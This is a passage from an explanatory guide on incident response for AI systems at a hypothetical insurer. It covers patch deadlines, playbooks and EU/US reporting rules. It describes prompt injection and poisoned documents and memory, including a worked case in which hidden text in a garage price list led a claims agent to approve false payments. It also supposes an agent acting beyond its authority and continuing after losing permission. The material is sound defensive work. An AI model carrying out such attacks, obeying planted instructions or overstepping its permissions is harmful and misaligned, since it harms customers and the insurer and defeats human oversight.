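Unlike Anthropic, Project Zero doesn't adjust its deadlines for severity, arguing that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Both organisations argue that keeping a flaw secret now protects users less because AI helps several parties find the same one. Project Zero adds that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

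A case from October 2026 supports the point about rediscovery. Researchers at the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that another company, Wiz, independently found both that flaw and a related one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* credits Wiz only with the related flaw, so Wiz may not have found the critical one.

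The repair took about two months, and OpenAI has turned the experience into a proposal for critical flaws that affect many products:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others, such as hosting companies, get early notice.
3. The responders involve governments.
4. Once the plans are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
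5. After releasing the patch, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

The maintainers decide who hears first, based on whom an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. OpenAI hasn't settled how long each stage should last. The plan also creates more opportunities for leaks because each stage before the patch brings in more people. Premature disclosures on 20 October, whatever their source, led the PHP responders to release the patch a day early.

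### Can maintainers keep up?

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". According to the security company VulnCheck, 100,000 vulnerabilities have already been discovered in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline might push them to fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones.

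Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replies that volunteer projects fixed all of her team's 2026 bug reports in less than 30 days, except one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can act quickly on a well-documented report. It doesn't show what happened to the other reports in their queues, so it doesn't answer the vendors' objection. Some maintainers are also clearly slower. Anthropic has still not published some serious flaws that are past its old 90-day deadline, and it is giving those maintainers 30 more days.

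Anthropic tries to reduce maintainers' work by having a person check its reports, suggesting a patch where it can, and agreeing a pace with a project before sending it many findings. These measures may help maintainers more than another month would, but they don't help with reports from less careful finders.

### What changes for a company that patches

The insurer installs most patches once a month. If a patch comes out ten days before the technical details, the insurer will install it after the details are published about two-thirds of the time. Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, also says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that monthly patching is now slower than disclosure.

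The insurer can't install every patch at once, so it has to prioritise. In IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance*, Vlad Korsunsky of the security company Tenable puts internet-facing systems first and treats a test system behind several firewalls as much less urgent. AI systems need one adjustment to this rule. The program that extracts text from uploaded invoices runs deep inside the insurer's network, but it opens files written by strangers. The insurer therefore gives it the same priority as the login page and patches serious flaws in both within two days.

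Every such patch also changes an AI system. A new version of the retrieval software may select different passages, which could make the assistant easier or harder to attack. The engineers run the regression set before installing the patch if there is time, and otherwise on the same day.

The insurer can prepare for some patches before they arrive. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it names the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without technical details (Willis, 2025). If a named product is in the insurer's inventory, the head of engineering can make sure someone is available to install the patch. The insurer is unlikely to receive early notice under OpenAI's plan, but its hosting company might, so the insurer asks the host what protection it would add before a patch is ready.

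Some software will never get a patch. The PHP maintainers released no official fix for version 8.1 or earlier, so companies still using those versions have to upgrade, find another source of fixes or take the system offline. The insurer therefore records each component's version and end-of-support date in its inventory. Before it adopts an open-source component, it checks how quickly the maintainers have responded to past security reports.

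## Writing incident response playbooks for AI systems

A playbook is a written sequence of decisions and actions for one type of incident, with a named owner for each. Responders use it when they have little time and incomplete information. The people who write it therefore try to settle likely disagreements in advance, such as whether an analyst on call at the weekend may switch off the AI agent that handles claims.

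### What AI adds to the ordinary response cycle

The usual starting point is NIST's guide SP 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the old four-phase cycle (preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; post-incident activity) with six functions. Nelson and colleagues explain that the old cycle suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and usually over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They left out detailed instructions because these change too often and vary too much between technologies.

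| Function | Ordinary work | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who may disconnect or shut down systems | Decide who may withdraw a tool, a prompt or a model version |
| Identify | List systems and their weaknesses | List the documents, memory, tools and suppliers behind each AI system |
| Protect | Restrict access and keep backups | Limit what agents can do; keep dated copies of prompts, documents and memory |
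| Detect | Watch logins, network traffic and malware alerts | Watch prompts, outputs, tool calls and their effects |
| Respond | Isolate machines and block accounts | Copy the system's state, then isolate the affected document, memory or tool |
| Recover | Restore from a clean backup | Retest repeatedly, and review the decisions the system made during the incident |

Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing many lessons as soon as responders identify them, instead of leaving them until the end as in the old cycle. When the hypothetical insurer finds a new attack, it adds it to its regression set the same day. It holds the full review within two weeks of closing the incident.

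Three other guides supply much of the AI detail. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an open project at the standards body OASIS, is the most useful on logs and evidence. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) has more on detection and on failures at a model provider. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is a short outline that covers only detection through recovery, and the institute says it is not a list of best practices. (It attributes the four-phase cycle to revision 3 of SP 800-61, but NIST presents that cycle as the previous model.)

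All three build on the ordinary incident response cycle. They recommend that companies record the model's inputs and outputs and which tools it used, and isolate only the affected part of a system where they can.

The guides are less helpful on who makes decisions and when a system is safe to return to service. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while OWASP has a "model governance lead" decide whether to roll it back or switch it off. Both organisations want tests before a system returns to service, but neither says how many attempts to run or what pass mark to require. The coalition's sample playbooks for prompt injection and poisoned memory omit the retest and end once someone has logged the incident. A company that copied them would have to add the retest, an owner for each step and time limits.

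### Detection signals

One of OWASP's sample alert rules fires when requests from a single IP address fail more than 50 content checks in ten minutes. It suspends the key used for those requests and notifies the person on call. Another blocks any output that looks like a password or key and replaces the exposed credentials. OWASP also suggests alerts that combine signals, such as a 20% fall in the model's confidence while unusual inputs triple.

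Alerts based on wording produce many false alarms. If the insurer's customer assistant receives 5,000 harmless messages a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, an analyst has 50 false alarms to read each day. The insurer therefore reviews these alerts in batches and calls someone immediately only for a suspicious effect, such as a letter that contains two customers' claim numbers or a sudden rise in payments to one garage. Alerts based on effects also catch malfunctions, which involve no suspicious wording, but some harm has already happened by the time they fire.

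To catch slow changes, the insurer also sends the assistant 30 fixed questions about cover every morning and compares the answers with the correct ones. OWASP recommends watching how a vendor's model responds to fixed inputs, because a change in its responses may reveal an unannounced update or tampering.

Companies will still learn of some incidents only from customer complaints. OWASP puts a company that relies on complaints at the lowest of four levels of detection, but a company at any level needs to read them. The insurer's telephone staff have a form for recording anything a caller says the assistant told them, and the form goes to the same queue as the automatic alerts.

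### Attack, misuse or malfunction

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sorts AI incidents into attacks on the AI, misuse of the AI or its data, and malfunctions. Suppose the insurer's assistant starts telling customers that their policies cover flood damage. An outsider may have planted a false document (an attack), an employee may have used legitimate access to change the guidance and help a friend's claim (misuse), or the assistant may be retrieving last year's policy wording (a malfunction).

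Security teams can easily overlook the third group. Nelson and colleagues define an incident as something that jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. Wrong answers from an assistant may not meet that definition. OWASP uses a broader one and cites Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. Nobody had attacked the airline, but a tribunal ordered it to compensate a customer.

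The insurer's responders work through these checks:

1. Read the inputs and retrieved documents for instructions or false statements that would benefit whoever wrote them.
2. Check whether the person using the system had permission for that particular purpose.
3. Run the same request on a sealed copy without the suspect material, several times.
4. Look for a change to the model, prompt, permissions or documents shortly before the problem began.

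The third check needs several runs because a single replay may fail by chance. The results can also be ambiguous. For example, OWASP's separate lists of warning signs for AI and cyber incidents both include a model file that doesn't match its recorded fingerprint.

Responders can restrict the system before they know whether an incident is an attack, misuse or a malfunction, so the insurer's incident form allows "unknown" for the first hour. The cause matters more afterwards. After an attack, the team looks for other victims and for other routes the attacker used. After misuse by an employee, the team involves the employee's manager and the personnel department. After a malfunction, the team looks for every customer who asked a similar question.

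### Incident severity levels

OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five kinds of impact and uses the highest score as the overall level, much as the insurer does with its risk tiers. An incident that scores 2 for its effect on the system's function but 4 for its effect on data is therefore critical.

The insurer uses three kinds of impact. It numbers the levels so that nobody confuses them with its ratings for vulnerabilities.

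| Level | Money lost | Personal data | Customers wrongly treated | Deadline for a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over £50,000 | Medical or bank details reach an outsider | More than 100 | 15 minutes |
| 3 | £1,000 to £50,000 | Other personal data reaches an outsider | 10 to 100 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | Under £1,000 | Data reaches the wrong employee | Fewer than 10 | 4 hours |
| 1 | None | None | None | Next working day |

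The responders raise the level by one if the harm is still growing and nobody knows the cause. They reconsider the level whenever they learn something important.

OWASP's example for a critical incident allows 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore the service. The insurer adopts the 15-minute limit for its own level 4. It sets no deadline for restoring service, because a deadline would put pressure on the team to reconnect an agent before anyone had tested the repair. The insurer restores a system when it passes its recovery test, and plans for staff to do the system's work until then.

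### Evidence to save first

Because AI incidents are hard to reproduce, the Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to keep the raw outputs and take copies before containment begins.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and raw outputs | What the system received and what it answered | The retention period ends |
| Model version, system prompt and settings | Which configuration failed | The vendor or an engineer updates it |
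| Retrieved documents, as the system saw them | Whether a document carried the attack | Somebody corrects or deletes the document |
| Memory | Whether false information persists between sessions | A reset clears it, or the agent overwrites it |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What the agent did and under whose authority | Another system's log expires |
| Times, user identities and session numbers | How events in different systems fit together | The systems use different clocks or identifiers |

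The coalition also suggests logging response times and the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Both cost little to store, and an unusual jump in either may mean that someone is extracting data or running up the company's bill.

Copying everything before containing anything could conflict with a 15-minute deadline, but some containment steps destroy evidence. For a system with memory, the coalition's list includes resetting the memory and deleting conversation history, either of which could erase the only trace of a poisoning attack. The insurer therefore automatically copies each agent's memory and document index every night. In an incident, the responders start with a restriction that doesn't change the data, such as requiring human approval of payments, and take fresh copies while it is in force. If personal data is still leaking, they stop the leak first and accept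 the loss of some evidence.

Storage space is rarely a good reason to limit logging. At 5,000 conversations a day and 50 kilobytes each, 90 days of logs take up 22.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Privacy is a better reason to limit it, because customers' messages contain medical and financial details. The insurer keeps full conversations for 90 days, lets only a few named people open them, and keeps copies of conversations involved in an incident for longer if the lawyer agrees.

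When an analyst uses a model to summarise thousands of log entries, the model may read the attacker's instructions in those logs. The coalition warns that attackers may target AI tools used in an investigation. The insurer runs its summarising model in a sealed environment with no tools, and a person checks any conclusion against the original entries.

### Containment and its costs

The insurer's containment options run from the mildest to the strongest.

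| Step | When it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block an input source | The team knows how the attack arrives | Honest messages from that source stop too, and an attacker may switch to another |
| Remove a tool | The harm depends on one kind of action | Staff have to carry out that action themselves |
| Require human approval | A person can recognise a bad decision before it takes effect | Staff time and delay; tired reviewers may approve almost everything |
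| Roll back the prompt, model, documents or memory | The team has a copy from before the problem began | Good changes since then disappear, and old flaws may return |
| Switch off | The team cannot limit the harm in any other way | Customers wait, and staff take over all the work |

The team can start at any row of the table. If it doesn't know the cause and can't reverse the harm, it should start with a strong measure and relax it later. The insurer would switch off an assistant that might be revealing medical details, but would let the claims agent keep preparing payments for people to approve.

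The claims agent makes 120 small payments a day, and a person needs about ten minutes to check each one. Human approval takes 20 staff hours a day, the work of nearly three people, which is expensive but possible for a week. At 1,200 payments a day, approval would take nearly 30 people, and the insurer would have to choose a different measure.

The Coalition for Secure AI also lists lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, as a way to contain a basic language model. This makes the output more predictable but not necessarily safer. If the model's most likely response is to follow the attacker's instructions, a lower temperature may make it do so more consistently.

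The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that, as a fallback, a system continue without document retrieval if the retrieved material is suspect. This keeps some of the service running, but an assistant without its documents may answer from general knowledge and get the insurer's terms wrong. The insurer's fallback therefore gives customers links to their policy wording and transfers any question about cover to a person.

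The institute also classifies systems by whether the company can see what they are doing and whether it can control them. A company that can control a system but not observe it tends to shut down too much, because it can't tell which part has failed. For example, the insurer can turn off its office assistant but can't see which emails the assistant retrieved, so if it suspected a poisoned email, it would have to turn the assistant off for everyone.

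### Why a patch is not enough for recovery

After an ordinary break-in, engineers can often fix the vulnerability and restore a clean backup. Similar repairs may not be enough for an AI system, because a reworded attack may still work and false information may remain in an agent's memory after someone removes the document it came from. If a company trains a model on past conversations, the attacker's text may also return in a later version, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to track which user inputs enter their training data.

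The containment steps also change the system. A rollback can bring back a weakness that engineers had already fixed, and a new filter can block genuine claims. The insurer therefore tests the recovered system under its usual retest rules and also runs the full regression set. The coalition recommends restoring service in stages, with closer monitoring and management approval at the main steps.

A technical repair also doesn't reverse the decisions the system has already made. OWASP includes these in the "blast radius" of an incident, along with other systems that used the affected output. If the renewals agent cancelled 40 policies because of false instructions, some customers may be driving without insurance. The insurer has to contact them before it revises the prompt.

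### Five playbooks

The insurer's playbooks all have the same fields, including a stop condition and a recovery test. When the stop condition is met, the owner or the owner's deputy must switch the system off without further discussion. The system must pass the recovery test before anyone lifts the restrictions.

**1. Prompt injection with data loss**

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Signal | A reply or letter contains another customer's details, or the system sends data to an unfamiliar address |
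| First hour | Turn off document search and outgoing messages; save the conversation and retrieved documents; block the source; search the logs for the same text; list whose data left; call the lawyer |
| Owner | Head of security |
| Stop condition | Data may still be leaving, or the team cannot tell within an hour what the attacker reached |
| Recovery test | The original attack and its variants reveal nothing, and the access rules confine every search to one customer's records |

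The response depends on where the instructions came from. In the coalition's sample playbook, responders suspend the session if the user typed the instructions, filter or remove the document if the system retrieved them, and take the agent offline if they are in its configuration. The insurer follows the same three-way split and searches for other affected sessions in every case.

**2. Poisoned documents or memory**

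| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Signal | Several wrong answers or decisions rely on the same source, or an agent's notes contain a rule that no employee wrote |
| First hour | Require approval of affected decisions; save the documents and memory; find the common source; move it out of reach without deleting it; hold new uploads; check other systems that read it |
| Owner | Owner of the affected system |
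| Stop condition | Staff cannot check the affected decisions before they take effect |
| Recovery test | With clean documents and restored memory, the attack produces no wrong decision and no new false note |

**3. An agent acting beyond its authority**

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Signal | The agent uses a tool it rarely needs, makes a burst of changes, or acts without a recorded consent |
| First hour | Withdraw the permission in the software; cancel queued actions; save the tool calls; list completed actions and reverse the most harmful; look for outside instructions and recent changes |
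| Owner | Owner of the agent |
| Stop condition | The agent continues after losing the permission, or reaches a system outside its task |
| Recovery test | The software refuses the action by every route, and the agent can still do its normal work |

Telling the agent to stop does not count as containment. The recovery test also includes vague requests from honest users, because an agent can exceed its authority even when there is no attacker.

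**4. Stolen credentials or model access**

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Signal | A key works from a new location, the bill jumps, or someone sends queries in bulk |
| First hour | Revoke the key; end open sessions; cap spending; get usage records from the vendor; list everything the key could read or change |
| Owner | Head of security |
| Stop condition | The intruder returns with another key, or has changed a prompt, tool or document |
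| Recovery test | The old key fails everywhere, all settings match a trusted copy, and the regression set gives its usual results |

This playbook covers the incident most like an ordinary security incident, and replacing the key is familiar work. Comparing the settings is the step specific to AI. An intruder who changed one sentence in the system prompt would leave no malware for a scanner to find, and if the insurer only replaced the key, it would go on using the altered system.

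**5. A failure at the model vendor**

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Signal | The service stops, the vendor reports a break-in, or the fixed morning questions get different answers |
| First hour | Call the vendor's security contact; move urgent work to staff; if tampering is possible, cut the connection and replace the keys; record when the problem began |
| Owner | Head of technology |
| Stop condition | The vendor confirms tampering, or cannot say which model version is running |
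| Recovery test | The vendor explains the cause in writing, the version now running passes a retest, and staff have rechecked decisions from the affected period |

OWASP recommends checking the affected outputs with another provider's model or an internal process. A second model can also take over during an outage, but only if the insurer has already tested it. Otherwise an untested model would be handling payments during an incident. The insurer keeps a standby model for the customer assistant and runs the regression set on it every week. It relies on staff to cover for the claims agent, because the standby model failed too many of the tests.

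### A poisoned document, hour by hour

In March, somebody poisons the documents that the claims agent searches. Approved garages upload their price lists to this document store, and the agent keeps notes about garages from one claim to the next.

| Time | What the team learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:10 | One garage has received 14 payments in a day, compared with a usual two a week | The analyst on call opens a level 3 incident |
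| 09:20 | The payments average £190, just below the £200 limit; the cause is unknown | The analyst requires human approval for every payment and calls the head of claims |
| 09:50 | The analyst has copied the conversations, documents, notes and settings | The head of claims keeps the restriction; the agent continues preparing payments |
| 10:20 | All 14 approvals used a price list from Friday, with hidden text saying that this garage's repairs need no inspection | The team treats the event as an attack, quarantines the list, suspends the garage's login and holds all garages' uploads |
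| 11:10 | On a sealed copy without the list, the agent still approves a false invoice in 4 of 10 attempts | The restriction stays while engineers look for another source |
| 11:40 | The agent's notes repeat the false rule in six places | Engineers restore Thursday night's notes and keep the poisoned set as evidence |
| 13:00 | The agent has approved 23 such payments since Friday; the customer assistant searches the same store | The bank stops five payments; staff check the assistant's answers about garages |
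| 14:30 | The login belonged to an employee who left the garage in February, and someone has changed the garage's bank details | The head of security starts playbook 4; the lawyer checks which notice deadlines apply |
| 17:00 | The agent rejects the false invoice in 20 trial attempts | Human approval continues, and evening payments wait until morning |
| Wednesday, 16:00 | In the full retest, 2 of 300 attempts succeed with reworded text | The agent does not return to approving payments alone |
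| Friday, 15:00 | The payment software now requires an inspection report that staff have checked; the retest passes | The head of claims and head of security lift the restriction; staff will check each new price list |

At 09:20 the analyst knew very little, but requiring human approval would limit the damage whether the cause was an attack, misuse or a malfunction. It also left the documents and notes intact. If the analyst had reset the agent's memory instead, the price list would have kept causing false payments and the investigators would have lost half of the explanation.

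An hour later, the team had found the malicious document. The most tempting mistake would have been to delete it, tell the head of claims that the problem was over and restore the agent. Tests on the sealed copy showed that about 40% of false invoices would still have got through, although ten attempts give only a rough figure. The engineers instead restored all the notes to Thursday's version, which removed about 300 genuine ones. They preferred that to deleting only the six bad notes they had found, since the agent might have saved the same rule in words they hadn't searched for.

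At 11:10 the head of technology asked whether to switch the agent off. The stop condition had not been met, because staff could still check every payment before it went out.

The payments came to £4,370, of which the bank recovered £950, leaving a loss of £3,420. Staff spent about 75 hours on human approval over the four days. The payment rule from the autumn requires a document that staff have checked, but it had not stopped the attack because each file contained a checked claim form. After the review, the engineers therefore examine every rule in the payment software for the same weakness, which is accepting any kind of document when the rule was meant to require a particular kind.

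### Usual faults

**No authority to switch off.** According to Nelson and colleagues, an incident policy includes the roles that may disconnect or shut down systems. The insurer's analysts can block a source, remove a tool or require human approval for up to four hours without asking anyone. If they are wrong, the insurer loses about half a day of staff time. The system owner, the head of security or their deputies can roll back the system or switch it off, and only the chief operating officer can overrule them, as with releases. For a bought product, the insurer also checks that its own staff can turn it off, since written authority is useless if only the supplier can do so.

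In one of the Japan AI Safety Institute's invented scenarios, a retailer's assistant tells customers that all returns are free because of an instruction hidden in its FAQ. No log shows the change, so none of the three companies that supplied or deployed parts of the system can find the cause. The retailer stops using the assistant and returns the project to the trial stage. A company can easily check for missing logs beforehand by choosing one of last month's payments and trying to reconstruct it from the logs, including the exact passages the agent retrieved.

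A company with no security contact at its vendor has to use a general support form, which is too slow when somebody is using a stolen key. The insurer's contract names a security contact and a substitute, and specifies which records the vendor will keep, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over. Nelson and colleagues say a contract should also limit what a provider may do on its own, such as immediately deactivating a service. The insurer keeps the contact list on paper and in a messaging service outside its own network, because the office assistant reads staff email and could be part of the incident.

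**No manual fallback.** Staff who haven't approved a claim for a year will be slow and may no longer have access to the payment system. Each day, the insurer has people handle a random 6 of the 120 small payments by hand. This takes an hour, keeps their logins and skills current, and shows whether the estimate of ten minutes per payment is still realistic.

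## Who must be notified after an AI incident, and by when

An AI incident can trigger several reporting deadlines, because most reporting rules depend on what the incident harmed and on the company's role, not on whether AI was involved. A leak of customers' details comes under data protection law, while a failure that stops payments may come under financial regulation. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that the organisation that developed or deployed an AI system may be liable when the system acts beyond its limits. It recommends checking product safety, consumer protection, contract, privacy and cyber reporting rules.

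### The main rules in the EU

These were the main EU duties in October 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the data protection law | The organisation that decides how and why to use the data, usually the deployer | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours; without undue delay for people at high risk | Data protection authority; the people affected |
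| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial companies, including most insurers | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; an update 72 hours after the first notice; a final report a month after the update | Financial regulator |
| NIS2, on the security of essential services | Companies in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a final report a month later | National cyber response team or regulator |
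| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Awareness of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cyber agency |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 if someone has died; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office |
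| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office |

The first three rules already apply and can bind a deployer. NIS2 applies through each country's own legislation. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the final provisions in Prighter's *Chapter 8*. They fall on manufacturers, but a deployer that publishes its own app may count as one. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR and NIS2, but these are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

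The cause of an incident matters more under some rules than others. The GDPR covers accidental disclosure, so it applies to a leak whether an attack, misuse or a malfunction caused it. Under DORA, an incident that affects a critical service is major if it involves malicious access that may lead to data loss. A malfunction is major only if it passes at least two other thresholds, such as the number of clients affected, the duration or the cost. A company that classifies an incident as major more than 24 hours after learning of it still has four hours from the classification to report it.

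### What the Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, complicated the start date of the AI Act's reporting duties. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by certain product safety laws.

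Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it took effect on 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, and until they apply, it is hard to see which providers would have to report. Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk obligations when it describes the delay. Treating reporting as delayed too is probably the better practical reading, although the Omnibus doesn't state it.

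A deployer's own duty is clearly postponed, because Article 26 is in Section 3, which starts on the later dates. The article will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

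The list of sensitive uses covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. The invented insurer sells home and motor policies, so the list does not cover its claims and renewals agents. If the insurer later sold health insurance and built an AI system to price it, it would be the provider of a high-risk system and would itself report incidents under Article 73.

If the same company provides a high-risk system and its underlying model, it will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. For systems on the list, Article 73 requires providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only violations of fundamental-rights law. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives NIS2 as an example of a law with equivalent reporting duties.

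The official text in the European Commission's *Article 73* also requires a provider to tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause. Resetting an agent's memory to see whether the fault disappears, without telling them first, could breach that rule. Testing a copy of the system would avoid the problem.

The Omnibus did not change the start date of *Article 55*, which has applied to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk since 2 August 2025. The article sets no number of days for reporting, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a reporting template that allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then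 sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A deployer has no duty under Article 55, though its account of what went wrong may alert the developer to the incident.

### The main rules in the United States

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Form 8-K | Most US companies with publicly traded shares | The company decides that a cyber incident is material to investors | Four business days | The public, through an SEC filing |
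| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation | Financial companies licensed there, including insurers | The company determines that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| New York's data breach law | Businesses that hold residents' private information | Discovery of the breach | 30 days | The residents affected and several state agencies |
| CIRCIA, the federal law on critical infrastructure | Companies that the final rule will define | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA |
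| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Knowledge or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

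The SEC rule has applied since December 2023. After discovering an incident, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a company that deploys a vendor's model may have to file after an incident at the vendor.

Companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA until its final rule takes effect. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that the agency was aiming for September. The rule was still pending on 4 September, when *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) discussed what it might contain.

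SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law applies to a company just because it deploys someone else's model. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than an insurer would use. The critical safety incidents it defines include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but would not include a leak of claim files.

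Every other state has its own data breach law, with different deadlines and definitions of private information. The insurer keeps a list of these rules for the states where it has customers, and its lawyer checks it each quarter.

### When does a company become aware?

Many of these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, discovers it or believes it has occurred, and that moment can be hard to identify with AI systems. A single odd answer might contain leaked data or something the model made up, and engineers may be unable to reproduce it.

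Joint guidance from European data protection authorities treats a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company can first investigate briefly whether a breach has occurred, but it has to start promptly. It can't delay being considered aware by leaving complaints unread, because it is also expected under the GDPR to have measures for detecting breaches quickly.

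The insurer can be reasonably certain of a breach without reproducing it. If its assistant tells a customer about a stranger's broken wrist, an analyst can search the claim files for the injury, name and claim number it gave. If they match a real claim, the insurer knows there was a breach, even if the next 100 attempts to reproduce it fail. The share of attempts that succeed helps to estimate how many other people were affected. If nothing matches, the assistant probably invented the details, and the insurer records the check in case someone later disputes the decision.

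Some harms are visible only as a pattern, which makes the moment much harder to determine. Suppose a recruitment tool normally rejects 5% of qualified applicants, but in its first month it rejects 3 of 20 qualified applicants over the age of 60. Chance alone would produce at least three rejections about one time in 13, so this is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of discrimination. After three months the tool has rejected 9 of 60. The rate is still 15%, but chance alone would produce at least nine rejections only about three times in a thousand.

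The company might have become aware in the first month, the third, or somewhere in between. No law sets a statistical threshold for awareness. A provider should therefore decide in advance what result will start a formal assessment and how long the assessment may take. It also has to allow for the number of comparisons, because if it checks 20 groups of applicants every month, a few will look suspicious by chance.

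Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and "in any event" within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the deadlines as starting when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found at least a likely link. The Act's definition gives this reading some support, because an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. But the words "in any event" suggest that the 15 days can run while engineers are still looking for the cause. Providers can send an incomplete first report, so they gain little by waiting for proof.

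The definition is open to dispute. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are undefined or vague, and that the Commission's draft guidance is meant to clarify them.

The insurer records when the first sign arrived, when an analyst confirmed the harm and when anyone classified the incident. It counts its deadlines from the first sign wherever it can, to avoid arguing with a regulator about the few hours in between. But notifying early can take staff away from containing a real incident to write to regulators about a false alarm, so the analyst has four hours to check for a match with real records before anyone sends a notice.

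### Notice between vendor and deployer

A deployer may learn about an incident only when its vendor reports it. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes personal data for the deployer must report a breach to it without undue delay, but the law sets no deadline in hours. Under the data protection authorities' guidance, the deployer counts as aware of the breach once the vendor has told it. A slow vendor therefore may not make the deployer miss its own deadline, but customers would still go without a warning in the meantime.

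Delays also add up along the supply chain. If the model vendor has 72 hours to tell the integrator, and the integrator has another 72 to tell the insurer, the insurer may hear nothing for six days. With 24 hours at each step, it would hear within two days.

The insurer asks for these clauses before it signs.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| Notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion | A vendor could spend weeks confirming an incident |
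| "Incident" includes malfunctions and unauthorised changes to the model | A definition limited to break-ins would miss both |
| The notice gives the model versions, dates and data affected, with updates every day | The insurer has to put these facts in its own reports |
| Subcontractors have the same deadline | The integrator can't pass on what it hasn't heard |
| The insurer may give the vendor's information to regulators | A confidentiality clause might otherwise delay a report |
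| The vendor helps with the investigation at no charge, or at a price fixed in advance | DORA requires this in financial companies' IT contracts |
| Neither company names the other in public without warning | Customers should not learn of a leak from a press release |

If a large vendor refuses to change its standard terms for one insurer, the insurer can choose another vendor or restrict the data it sends. It should also check what it must report itself. Vendors' terms often require customers to report stolen keys or misuse quickly, and late notice under the insurer's own cyber insurance policy could put a claim at risk.

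### One data leak and its deadlines

In this example, the insurer has one subsidiary in Ireland and another licensed in New York. The parent company's shares trade in New York, and it files the same forms as a US company. Both subsidiaries use the customer assistant on the web and in the insurer's app.

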